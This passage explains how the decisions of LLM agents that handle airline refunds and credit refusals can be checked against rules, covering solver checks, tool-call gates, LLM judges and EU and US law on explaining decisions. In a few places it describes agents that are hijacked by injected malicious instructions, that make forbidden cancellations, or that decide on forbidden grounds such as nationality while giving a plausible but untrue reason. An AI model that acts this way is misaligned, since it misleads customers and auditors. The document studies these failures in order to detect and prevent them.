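A rule about outcomes limits which decisions the agent may make, given the facts. An example is "no refund after 24 hours without a covered reason" (leaving aside flights the airline cancels). Anyone who has the facts and the decision can check this rule without knowing how the agent decided. A rule about reasons limits what may influence the agent. For example, a passenger's nationality must play no part in the decision. The facts and the decision can't show whether the agent followed this rule, because a refusal looks the same whether or not nationality contributed to it.

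### Both kinds of rule in the refund case

Suppose the agent wrongly grants our passenger a refund and defends it by writing "the passenger is insured". The rules are

$$\text{grant} = T \lor C \lor (I \land R).$$

She cancelled after 30 hours and the flight is operating, so $T$ and $C$ are false and only $I \land R$ could justify the refund. The agent's defence establishes $I$ but leaves out $R$, the condition that the insurance covers her reason. The insurance doesn't cover a change of plans, so the refund breaks the rules. The result of the check doesn't depend on what defence the agent offers, or whether it offers one.

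To check the rule about nationality, an auditor needs either a faithful explanation of the agent's decision or a test that changes only the passenger's nationality. Faithful explanations of opaque agents are hard to get, so the test is usually more practical, but it has to be designed carefully.

- The auditor has to pick cases where nationality could matter. If the agent refuses everyone from one country, it refuses our passenger whatever her nationality, because she doesn't qualify anyway. The fault appears only when the auditor changes the nationality of someone who is owed a refund.
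- A passenger's name, phone number or language may also reveal where she comes from. If the auditor changes only the passport field, the agent can still respond to the rest.
- Because the agent's decisions vary between runs, the auditor needs almost 1,100 independent conversations for each nationality to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 20% to 25%.

The more completely rules determine outcomes, the less room an agent has to act on forbidden reasons. If four facts determine every refund and the agent always decides correctly, a customer's nationality can't change the result. But nationality can still influence choices the rules leave open, such as whether an aunt's illness counts as a covered reason or whether to ask for a medical certificate.

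### Translating written rules into logic

Bastani and colleagues proved properties of a whole decision tree in advance. With an agent built on a language model, developers usually have to check one decision at a time. Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud company, sells a tool for this called Automated Reasoning checks. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, a paper mostly by AWS researchers that first appeared in November 2025, describe how it works:

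1. A language model splits the company's document into passages and translates each into variables and logical rules.
2. Employees can review the rules and test them on examples.
3. When a chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises $P$ (the stated facts) and a conclusion $C$.
4. A solver compares the three translations. By default, the tool reports an ambiguity unless all three agree in meaning.
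5. The solver tests the conclusion against the premises and the company's rules $M$.

The main findings would look like this for refunds:

| Finding | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | $M$ and $P$ guarantee $C$ | "You are insured and your reason is covered, so you get a refund." |
| Invalid | $M$ and $P$ rule out $C$ | "You cancelled late, the flight is operating and your reason is not covered, but you get a refund." |
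| Satisfiable | $C$ could be true or false | "You cancelled late and the flight is operating, but you are insured, so you get a refund." |

In the last case, the solver also returns one scenario in which the conclusion is true and one in which it is false. Here the relevant difference is whether the insurance covers the reason, so the tool finds the condition missing from the agent's defence.

A solver can also find exceptions that language models miss. In the paper's example, a pensioner with $35.40 wants to visit a park where the low-season fee is $37.50. A 40% discount, a $10 processing fee and 10% tax bring the price to $35.75, so a chatbot tells her that she can't afford it. But the park also sells $15 of credit for $9. Using the credit cuts her discount to 25%, but her total, including tax and the price of the credit, falls to $35.34. The solver found this option, while Claude Sonnet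 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted the chatbot's answer.

### What "99% accuracy" measures

AWS makes strong claims for the product. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) has the claim in its title, and AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) promises up to 99% accuracy "at detecting correct responses". The company's own researchers report something different. They tested the tool on 563 answers to questions about policy documents, three times each, using rules that nobody had reviewed. They compared it with language models acting as judges:

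| Checker | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS's tool | 169 (14.9%) | 10 (1.8%) | 5.6% |
| Three LLM judges, all agreeing | 366 (32.4%) | 30 (5.4%) | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 622 (55.0%) | 49 (8.8%) | 7.3% |

The figure closest to the advertised one is the tool's "soundness" of 99.4%, meaning that 10 of its 1,689 decisions were wrong approvals. A tool that approved nothing would score 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge that a tool can raise its soundness by abstaining, but argue that companies mainly want to know how likely any given request is to be wrongly approved. That's reasonable, but most people wouldn't call it accuracy, which by the usual definition was 42.4% on this test.

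The tool approved far fewer wrong answers than the judges, mostly because it approved far fewer answers overall. The researchers made most of the wrong answers mechanically, for example by deleting a condition, so the tool may perform differently on mistakes chatbots make on their own.

They reply that the chatbot can revise an unapproved answer using the tool's feedback or pass it to a person. In a test on policies from six businesses, which had been refined with human help, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. The same tool approved the answers, though, so the increase isn't independent evidence that the revised answers were right.

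### Blocking an action before it happens

AWS's tool reports its findings but doesn't block anything, according to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*. A report comes too late if the agent has already cancelled a flight. Developers can instead put a gate between the agent and its tools. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), such a gate checked each proposed booking change against the τ²-Bench airline rules and the current database. It refused 33 calls, including 14 cancellations that the rules didn't allow and 8 incorrect compensation payments. The agent's success rate rose by 15 percentage points (95% interval 4 to 26), and its rate of wrongful actions fell by 19 points (8 to 30).

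Some rules concern the order of events. The agent may have to look up a booking and get the passenger's confirmation before cancelling it. Temporal logic can express this with operators such as ONCE, which means "at some earlier point". For a booking $b$:

$$\text{cancel}(b) \rightarrow \text{ONCE}(\text{lookup}(b)) \land \text{ONCE}(\text{confirm}(b)).$$

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) enforces such rules with a gate built in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The gate intercepts each tool call and takes the facts from the database and a log of earlier events, so the agent can't get a call through just by claiming that the passenger has agreed. It allows the call only if some rule permits it, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies and no necessary fact is missing. Otherwise it returns the name of the failed rule with a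 hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm".

That message is a faithful explanation of the block, because the failed rule caused the block. It doesn't explain why the agent attempted the action.

The researchers proved that the gate allows a call only if the call satisfies the formal rules. They then tested it on five Qwen models of different sizes in the retail, airline and telecom tasks of τ²-Bench. Without the gate, the agents made at least 33 calls that the formal rules forbid, and with it they made none. The proof guarantees that the gate blocks all such calls if the facts are right and every call goes through it.

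The agents' success rate was 72.7% without the gate and 68.9% when the gate blocked calls without giving a reason, a statistically significant drop. When the gate named the failed rule, the rate was 70.9%, and the difference from 72.7% could be due to chance. The reasons also helped agents meet the missing requirement and complete the action, which they did in 9.1% of blocked cases, compared with 5.5% without reasons.

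Lean can also search for a small change to a blocked call that would make the rules allow it, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation with a proof. It found such a change for 88 of the 252 blocked calls whose only problem was a wrong value. In 64 of these, the change was to send the refund to the original payment method. Sankar and colleagues ran this search after the experiment, so they don't know how much it would have helped the agents.

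A strict gate can stop most attacks but also keep agents from completing harmless tasks. In a separate test, attackers tried to hijack the agents with malicious instructions, and the researchers set the gate to block all changes to records. The gate reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also reduced the share of harmless tasks the agents completed from 53.1% to 12.5%.

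A gate also checks only tool calls, and a refusal may not involve one. The faulty refund agent that never checks insurance would tell an eligible passenger "no" without calling a tool, so the gate would have nothing to block. To catch this, the airline also has to run the rules on the facts after every refusal.

### Rules that depend on the conversation

*PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of the requirements in the τ²-Bench airline rules depend on what someone said or did earlier. A program that sees only the details of a tool call can't check whether the agent offered insurance or whether the passenger agreed to the change.

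A program can search the messages but may miss their meaning. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) write rules in a logical language. For example, a rule might block a protected action unless an approval is on record. Kang and colleagues point out that the published airline version of this system looks for keywords. A rule that looks for "ill" would miss "Mum has been taken to hospital".

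Kang and colleagues instead had a language model read the conversation and the company's rules before every change to a booking. The model could allow the change, or block it and tell the agent what was missing. They compared this check with fixed code on 50 airline tasks. The table shows the share of tasks that each agent got right in all four attempts.

| Agent | No check | Fixed code | Language model |
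|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

When the language model did the checking, all three agents succeeded every time on the 24 tasks where they should refuse. Claude also did so with the fixed code, but its success on the 26 tasks that needed a change to a booking fell from 50% to 19% because the code also blocked legitimate changes. A version of the language model that couldn't see the conversation approved no changes in 104 attempts at these 26 tasks.

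The improvement is clear only when the results for all three agents are combined, because several of the separate estimates are compatible with no effect. The method also has no proof, so the perfect score on 24 tasks doesn't guarantee that an agent will refuse the next time it should.

Developers can turn some questions about a conversation into recorded facts. In Sankar and colleagues' design, the passenger must confirm each change on a trusted screen, and each confirmation applies only to that change. In their experiments, another language model simulated the screen, and the proof doesn't cover that model's mistakes. This approach works for consent, but a passenger's confirmation can't settle whether a family illness counts as a covered reason.

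### Explaining a conflict between rules

An agent can also use its rules to plan, so that it avoids forbidden actions instead of running into a gate. Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions*, describe a shopping robot whose owner wants a pair of glasses and a watch. It can afford only one of them. For each object $o$ it has two rules, where $\mathbf{G}$ means "always" and $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some point":

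$$\begin{aligned}
&\mathbf{G}\,\neg(\text{leave} \land \text{holding}(o) \land \neg\text{bought}(o))\\
&\mathbf{F}\,(\text{leave} \land \text{holding}(o))
\end{aligned}$$

The first rule forbids stealing, and the second requires the robot to bring everything home. The first has a higher priority, so no number of extra items can justify a theft. The robot buys the glasses and leaves.

If someone asks why it didn't leave with everything, the program constructs the best alternative plan in which it does, which is to pick up both items, buy the watch and leave. It then compares the rules that each plan breaks and answers that the alternative would have broken a more important rule. If the person asks which rule, it answers that it would have left with glasses it hadn't bought. If someone asks why it bought the glasses, it answers that buying the watch instead would have been equally good.

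These explanations are faithful because they use the same ranking that produced the plan. *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (2019) describes the same system, in which users can also ask what the robot would have done without a particular rule.

Kasenberg and colleagues showed transcripts to 89 people, who found these explanations easier to understand than vague ones ("the alternative would have broken more important rules") or word-for-word translations of the formulas. They also felt they understood the robot's decisions better. Nobody tested whether the participants could predict what the robot would do next. The method also assumes that every action has a known result, which is rarely true when an agent is talking to a passenger.

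### Models that learn written principles

A company can also train the model on its principles. OpenAI uses a method called deliberative alignment to train models to recall its written safety rules and reason about them before answering. Anthropic trains Claude using a constitution, a document that states principles in ordinary prose. A model trained this way can apply a principle to a case that nobody listed, such as an airport closed by volcanic ash.

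Such training doesn't guarantee any particular decision, because nothing outside the model enforces the principles. Citing a principle in the chain of thought is a self-explanation like any other, so it doesn't prove that the model used the principle to reach its answer. Training that rewards a model for citing the right principle could make it better at citing principles than at following them.

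Kang and colleagues' results without a check are indirect evidence of how well models apply written rules. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each refused correctly in all four attempts on 18 of the 24 tasks where they should have refused, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on 23. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) reproduces a complete failure by the older Claude Sonnet 4 on a similar set of airline rules. The models were given the rules in these tests, so the results don't show how reliably a model recalls principles from training.

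### Judges that grade finished decisions

An LLM judge can grade finished runs against all of a company's written rules, including those nobody has translated into logic. But the judge is also a model and can be wrong. The jury in Li and colleagues' security study missed most of the incorrect analyses.

Sankar and colleagues used a judge alongside their gate. The judge flagged 9.7% of runs without the gate and 6.5% of runs with the gate and its hints, although every call in the second group satisfied the formal rules. The researchers examined the 88 flagged runs in that group and found that some of the flags were mistakes. For example, the judge flagged 18 activations of mobile roaming that were allowed because the customer's line was abroad. Other flags pointed to requirements missing from the formal rules, or to confirmations that the system had recorded wrongly. A proof couldn't have found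 these problems, because it assumes the rules and the recorded facts are correct.

Developers can also train a model specifically as an auditor. *PROBE* (2026) does this for a flight-booking assistant with 20 rules. The training signal comes from programs that detect violations, so the auditor can learn to catch only the kinds of violation that those programs detect.

Any judge of an agent's decisions needs the actual rules. In *Veritas* (2026), a coding agent had to write a checker for an airline task without seeing the airline's rules. It inferred from the stored bookings that basic-economy passengers get no free bags. But the rules give a silver member one free bag per passenger, and the agent under test had correctly booked one. The database recorded what travellers had booked, not what they were entitled to. Similarly, if an airline trained a judge on its past refund decisions, the judge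 could learn employees' habits and apply them as rules.

### Vague terms and faulty translations

A proof doesn't help if the translation behind it is wrong, as An and colleagues show with Ryanair's refund policy. An early sentence denies a refund to anyone whose flight operated but who didn't travel. Later sections list exceptions, including passengers whom the airline refused to let on board. The automatic translation turned both into absolute rules:

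$$\begin{aligned}
\text{operated} \land \neg\text{travelled} &\rightarrow \neg\text{refund}\\
\text{denied boarding} &\rightarrow \text{refund}
\end{aligned}$$

When a chatbot correctly told a passenger in this position that she would get a refund, the tool reported that her situation was impossible. It also showed the two conflicting rules, so a person could see what to fix.

An omission is harder to notice because it may not cause a contradiction. If a translation dropped "reason covered" from our refund rules, they would become $T \lor C \lor I$. These rules are consistent, but a checker that used them would approve the defence "the passenger is insured".

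Mistakes can also make the rules too strict. Two of Sankar and colleagues' rules were stricter than the written ones, and 164 blocked calls broke only those two.

Reviewing the rules helps. After several person-hours of corrections to the Ryanair rules, wrong approvals fell from two to none in 62 tests, and the share of correct answers that the tool approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. But only about a third of the tests were new, so some of the improvement may come from fitting the rules to the old tests. In June 2026, AWS announced tools that reduce the manual work, and acknowledged that the results depend on how well a company defines its policy (*Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*, 2026).

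Sometimes a policy has no correct translation because its wording is ambiguous. Under Ryanair's policy, passengers "may be entitled" to a refund after a five-hour delay, but it is unclear whether this includes people who took the delayed flight, and only someone at the airline can decide that.

Unclear wording is common even in the data researchers use to test translation. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which translates sentences into temporal logic, removed 48% of the examples in existing test sets after finding ambiguities and inconsistencies. It then scored 96.4% and 100% on two strictly filtered sets, but real policies are not filtered this way. With driving laws, its main difficulty was that the formal vocabulary lacked terms for what the laws describe.

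AWS's documentation warns that the tool may also overlook details that its rules have no variable for. For example, if no variable covers whether a doctor's note is fake, the tool may find valid a student's claim that he can submit homework late because he has a fake doctor's note.

*Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) argues that temporal logic may not suit every rule either. One difficulty is that people often have rules for what to do after someone breaks a rule. Suppose the agent must never cancel a flight without confirmation, and must restore the booking at once if it does. After one unconfirmed cancellation, the formula for "never" stays false for the rest of the run, whether or not the agent restores the booking.

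Software can catch some faults in the translation of written rules into code. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), a program rejects rules that contradict each other or have no effect, and a language model judges whether the remaining rules match the original text. Even a fully formal check therefore depends on a judgment that the coded rules mean the same as the written ones.

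### The right rule for a decision made on other grounds

Suppose the agent refuses our passenger because of her nationality but tells her that her insurance doesn't cover a change of plans. The gate would have nothing to block, and AWS's tool would find the answer valid. An LLM judge would probably approve it too, unless the chain of thought mentioned her nationality. Sankar and colleagues state that their guarantee covers the agent's actions but not its reasoning.

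The agent has broken the rule about nationality, although nothing has gone wrong if the airline only cares about outcomes, since the passenger wasn't owed a refund. A correct explanation hides the fault, which appears only when someone changes the suspected cause in the right case, as in the self-driving-car example, where swapping the genders changed the model's choice.

The airline can make that test much easier by having the language model extract the four facts and ordinary code make the decision. The code never receives the passenger's nationality, so nationality can influence the decision only through the facts the model extracts. An auditor can then send the model the same message with different nationalities and see whether its entry for "reason covered" changes. Each attempt takes one short query instead of a whole conversation. She would still have to check whether the agent asks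 passengers of some nationalities for more evidence.

### Formal checks or judgment

A formal check always gives the same result for the same facts, however persuasive the agent's message is. It can identify the condition that failed and sometimes provides a proof. These are strong advantages for an agent that handles thousands of similar refunds.

Judgment is better suited to cases that the rules didn't anticipate and to facts that exist only in conversation. A person can see that denying a refund to a passenger the airline kept off the plane makes no sense, even if the formula requires it. But people and models are inconsistent and open to persuasion, and a judge that reads an agent's defence may accept it for the same reasons the agent did.

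The choice of checker depends partly on the costs of mistakes and reviews. On An and colleagues' test, AWS's tool approved 39 fewer wrong answers than Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, but also approved 492 fewer answers overall. If a person reviews every answer that isn't approved and always gets it right, AWS's tool is the better choice when a wrong approval costs more than about 13 reviews. A third of the answers in that test were wrong. If only 5% were wrong and the checkers' error rates stayed the same, the threshold would be about 110 reviews. Such a cautious checker is therefore harder to justify for a more accurate agent, unless a single mistake is very expensive.

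Developers can also combine the two. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026), which is unrelated to Kang and colleagues' system of the same name, reviews confidentiality agreements this way. Language models answer small questions about the text, and a program applies the company's rules to the answers. For refunds, a model might answer "What reason did the passenger give?" and "Does the insurance list it?" If the decision is wrong, an employee can see which answer caused it.

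The airline could decide which questions to leave to judgment by having two insurance specialists separately review the same 200 real cases. If they nearly always agree on what counts as a covered reason, the airline can probably write down their standard and formally check decisions against it. If they often disagree, any formula would favour one specialist's reading, and passengers should at least be able to ask a person to reconsider.

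## What the law requires an explanation to contain

Someone who wants a human to reconsider an agent's decision needs to know the reasons for it, and European Union and United States law sometimes entitle her to those reasons. An airline refund may be too minor to qualify, but a loan usually isn't, so this section uses a refusal of credit as its example instead of the refund.

Suppose a bank's agent must grant a loan if any of these holds:

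1. the applicant's savings cover the loan;
2. somebody guarantees it;
3. she has a permanent job, and her debt repayments, including the new loan, would take at most 35% of her income.

The applicant has little in savings and no guarantor. She has a permanent job that pays €2,000 a month, but her repayments would be €840, or 42% of her pay, so the agent refuses her. The logic is the same as in the refund rules. A faulty version of this agent, which never checks rule 3, also refuses her.

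### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation's introduction is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may still make such decisions if a contract requires it, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

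Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to tell people about such decisions when obtaining their data, and Article 15 lets people ask for the same information later. In each case the organisation must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain what the processing could mean for the person.

The word "solely" could leave a large loophole, since a bank might have an employee approve every refusal and argue that a person made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed the loophole in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. It is less clear whether this reasoning applies when a bank uses its own agent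 and an employee nearly always accepts the agent's proposals.

None of these articles mentions a right to an explanation of a particular decision. That phrase appears only in recital 71, part of the regulation's introduction, and recitals don't create rights by themselves, so lawyers argued for years about whether the right existed.

### A contract for €10 a month

The CJEU settled much of that argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret meant it did not have to tell her anything more.

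In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the law. The agency had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information she received also included a score that showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the refusal. After the judgment the agency provided nothing further, and when the city authority responsible for enforcement decided that the agency had done enough, CK sued again.

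An expert appointed by the second court thought CK should get the data used about her, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also have to list, in the expert's view, scores it had calculated by the same method during the six months before and after hers. The court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

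The CJEU held in February 2025 that people have a right to an explanation of how an automated decision about them was made and of its result. The organisation must concisely and intelligibly explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The person must be able to understand which of their data was used. The organisation must do this even if its model is complicated.

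The judges also ruled that neither sending a complex formula nor describing every step in detail is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. They suggested that the Austrian court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the judges didn't require it.

The judges reached this view partly by comparing translations of the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese texts call for "useful" information, the Romanian text calls for "relevant" information, and the English and German words can mean either intelligible or valuable. The judges treated these meanings as complementary, so the information must be both useful to the person and understandable to her.

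The words "actually applied" matter most for the reliability of explanations, because they make faithfulness a legal requirement. A plausible account of some other procedure isn't enough. In CK's case, the agency had to explain how it arrived at the real assessment, including why this differed from the score it had sent her. But the CJEU didn't adopt the expert's list or say that the explanation must contain enough for her to verify it herself. It also offered no test of faithfulness, so an applicant may be unable to tell whether the explanation she receives is true.

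### Trade secrets

A bank may not want competitors or applicants to know that its limit is 35%. The CJEU held that if an organisation claims the information is a trade secret or would reveal other people's data, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person can see.

Austrian law had excluded access, as a general rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU found that EU law doesn't allow this, because it requires the interests to be weighed in each case. That may still not lead to full disclosure. For example, the authority could let the bank keep its limit secret but require it to tell our applicant that her repayments were too high for her income.

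This arrangement also lets an authority see evidence that the applicant may never see. With the model and the logs, the authority could rerun the applicant's case with lower repayments and find that the faulty agent still refuses. The judgment makes this check possible when the bank claims secrecy, but doesn't describe how to do it.

### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act regulates some AI systems as "high-risk". Annex III lists high-risk uses, including assessing whether a person is creditworthy. Handling airline refunds is not on the list.

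The act has three main provisions on explanation. Article 13 requires the company that supplies a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output. Article 26 requires that organisation to tell people when it uses an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about them. Neither article entitles our applicant to an explanation of her own case.

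Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a person affected by a decision ask the organisation that made it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk (*Article 86*). The right applies when the organisation bases the decision on the output of an Annex III system, apart from systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

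Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so an employee's approval wouldn't defeat a claim as it might under the GDPR. But the AI system must have played a large part, since the recital that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 86* describes decisions based "mainly" on its output. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It will probably be most useful to people affected by decisions that involved both an AI system and an employee.

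In July 2026 the EU postponed part of the act through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) sets out the old and new dates.

| Provision | Original date | Present date |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 26, for uses listed in Annex III, such as credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13 and 26, for AI in regulated products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
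| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

The right in Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, because the Omnibus did not amend or postpone it. The Omnibus postponed three sections of the act's Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which follows the act's general application date.

It is unclear whether anyone can use the right in Article 86 yet. It applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections. A bank could argue that no system will legally be high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that lawmakers could have explicitly postponed the right if they had wanted to.

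For high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date, an amended transitional rule applies the act to the organisations involved only if the design later changes significantly. Read literally, the rule also limits Article 86, so a bank that starts using its credit agent in November 2027 and doesn't change the design significantly might never have to answer a request for an explanation under that article. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Until a court rules on these questions, our applicant has a safer claim under the GDPR.

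### Credit refusals in the United States

US law gives people no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but it has required reasons for refusals of credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses her, it must either give its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. These rules apply whether a person, a formula or a neural network made the decision.

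The reasons must be specific, and they must be the principal ones. Under Regulation B, a lender can't just say that the applicant didn't meet its internal standards or that her score was too low. According to the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered, which resembles the CJEU's "actually applied", and giving more than four is unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "repayments too high for income" is enough, without mentioning the 35% limit.

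In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for these rules, took the position that a lender may not use a model if its complexity prevents the lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. The CFPB also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate them. In a second circular, in 2023, it told lenders not to pick the closest reason on its sample list if that didn't describe the real reason.

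The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so this guidance may no longer be in effect, and anyone who wants to rely on either circular would need to check its status with the agency. Withdrawing a circular would remove the agency's interpretation but not the duty itself, which comes from the statute and Regulation B. A lender that can't identify the real reasons for a refusal would still struggle to comply.

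### Five explanations of the same refusal

The bank could explain its refusal with any of the tools described earlier. The table compares each tool, used alone, with the wording of the rules. A court might read the rules differently.

| Explanation | GDPR | Article 86 | US credit law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule trace: all three rules failed | Strong if short | Gives the main elements, but not the employee's part | Strong |
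| Attribution list: savings −0.30, repayments −0.22 | Doubtful | Weak | Close to normal practice, if accurate |
| Counterfactual: granted if repayments were €140 lower | Close to the CJEU's suggestion | Gives one main element | May omit a principal reason |
| Self-explanation: "Your repayments are too high" | Clear, but lawful only if true | Same | Same |
| Log: every lookup, message and approval | Too detailed to send whole | Best evidence of the AI system's role | Supports the reasons, but doesn't state them |

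A rule trace works well here because the bank has only three rules. If it had 300, printing all of them would be the kind of step-by-step description the CJEU rejected, so the bank would have to select the conditions that decided the case.

US practice accepts attribution more readily than EU law does. The commentary to Regulation B allows the lender to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and to report the factors on which she fell furthest short. If the score is a simple sum of points, SHAP gives the same shortfalls when those people are the baseline. For a neural network, though, SHAP can give zero to a factor that matters, as it did with the passenger's insurance, so the list could leave out a principal reason. In the EU, the agency's statement about "equal weighting" also gave information about weights, but CK could learn almost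 nothing from it about why the result was bad.

The counterfactual explanation is the most useful to our applicant. At her income, repayments are limited to €700 a month, so she needs to cut hers by €140, perhaps by choosing a smaller loan. But this explanation leaves out other ways to succeed, such as finding a guarantor or earning €400 a month more. A US lender would also have to consider whether her lack of savings was a principal reason for the refusal.

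The self-explanation violates both the GDPR and US credit law if it comes from the faulty agent, which never considered her repayments. It would still appear to meet every requirement, because it is short, specific and easy to understand.

The bank should keep a log, though a log wouldn't help the applicant much by itself. It records what the agent looked up and whether the employee who approved the refusal opened the file. This record matters for Article 86 and for any argument that the decision wasn't solely automated. If ordinary code applies the three rules, the bank can generate the reasons and the counterfactual from that code, and use the log to show where the income figure came from.

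### Does the right give people anything they can use?

Legal scholars initially disputed whether the right existed. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR's binding articles entitled people only to limited information about how a system works, not to an explanation of a particular decision. The CJEU has rejected that reading for solely automated decisions, but another objection remains.

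Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, also writing in 2017, warned of a "transparency fallacy". Most people don't have the time, money or expertise to turn an explanation into a successful challenge, so an explanation may only appear to protect them. Many harms also fall on groups. A woman who is told accurately why she was refused a loan can't see from this that the bank refuses women more often than men with the same finances. Edwards and Veale saw more promise in outside scrutiny and in duties on organisations, such as assessing a system's risks before using it.

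CK's case supports them, since few people would persist as long as she did after being refused a €10-a-month phone contract. She won a final judgment in 2019, but in 2025 the courts were still deciding what the agency had to tell her.

On the other side, Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles argued in 2017 that the right should be judged by its function, so an explanation is meaningful if it enables a person to exercise her other rights. The CJEU reasoned similarly that people who don't understand a decision can't contest it effectively. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, adds that people need explanations to detect errors and discrimination. BEUC campaigns for such a right but concedes part of the sceptics' point by asking the EU to link explanations to enforcement and redress.

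Wachter and Mittelstadt later made a more practical proposal with Chris Russell, recommending counterfactuals because they can help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time, without anyone having to inspect the model's internal workings. Our applicant, for example, could use the €140 figure without a lawyer.

CK's case also supports this side, because her request revealed that the agency's account of her finances contradicted the assessment that had lost her the contract. A general review of the system might never have found the contradiction. The right can also affect organisations before anyone uses it, because a bank that may have to explain any refusal has a reason not to buy an agent whose refusals it can't explain.

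An individual's request can start an investigation that an authority is better equipped to finish, so the two sides are less opposed than they seem. The sceptics are right that the applicant, who sees only one decision, can't be the main check on whether an explanation is faithful.

Nobody can tell from the legal arguments how often explanations change anything. A bank and a regulator could find out by randomly giving refused applicants a bare refusal, a list of principal reasons or a counterfactual, then sending everyone the full legally required explanation soon afterwards. Specialists would recheck every refusal in the trial. If explanations help, wrongly refused applicants should more often challenge the decision and win, while correctly refused applicants should be more likely to qualify when they next apply. If explanations only reduce complaints, the sceptics' worry would look justified.
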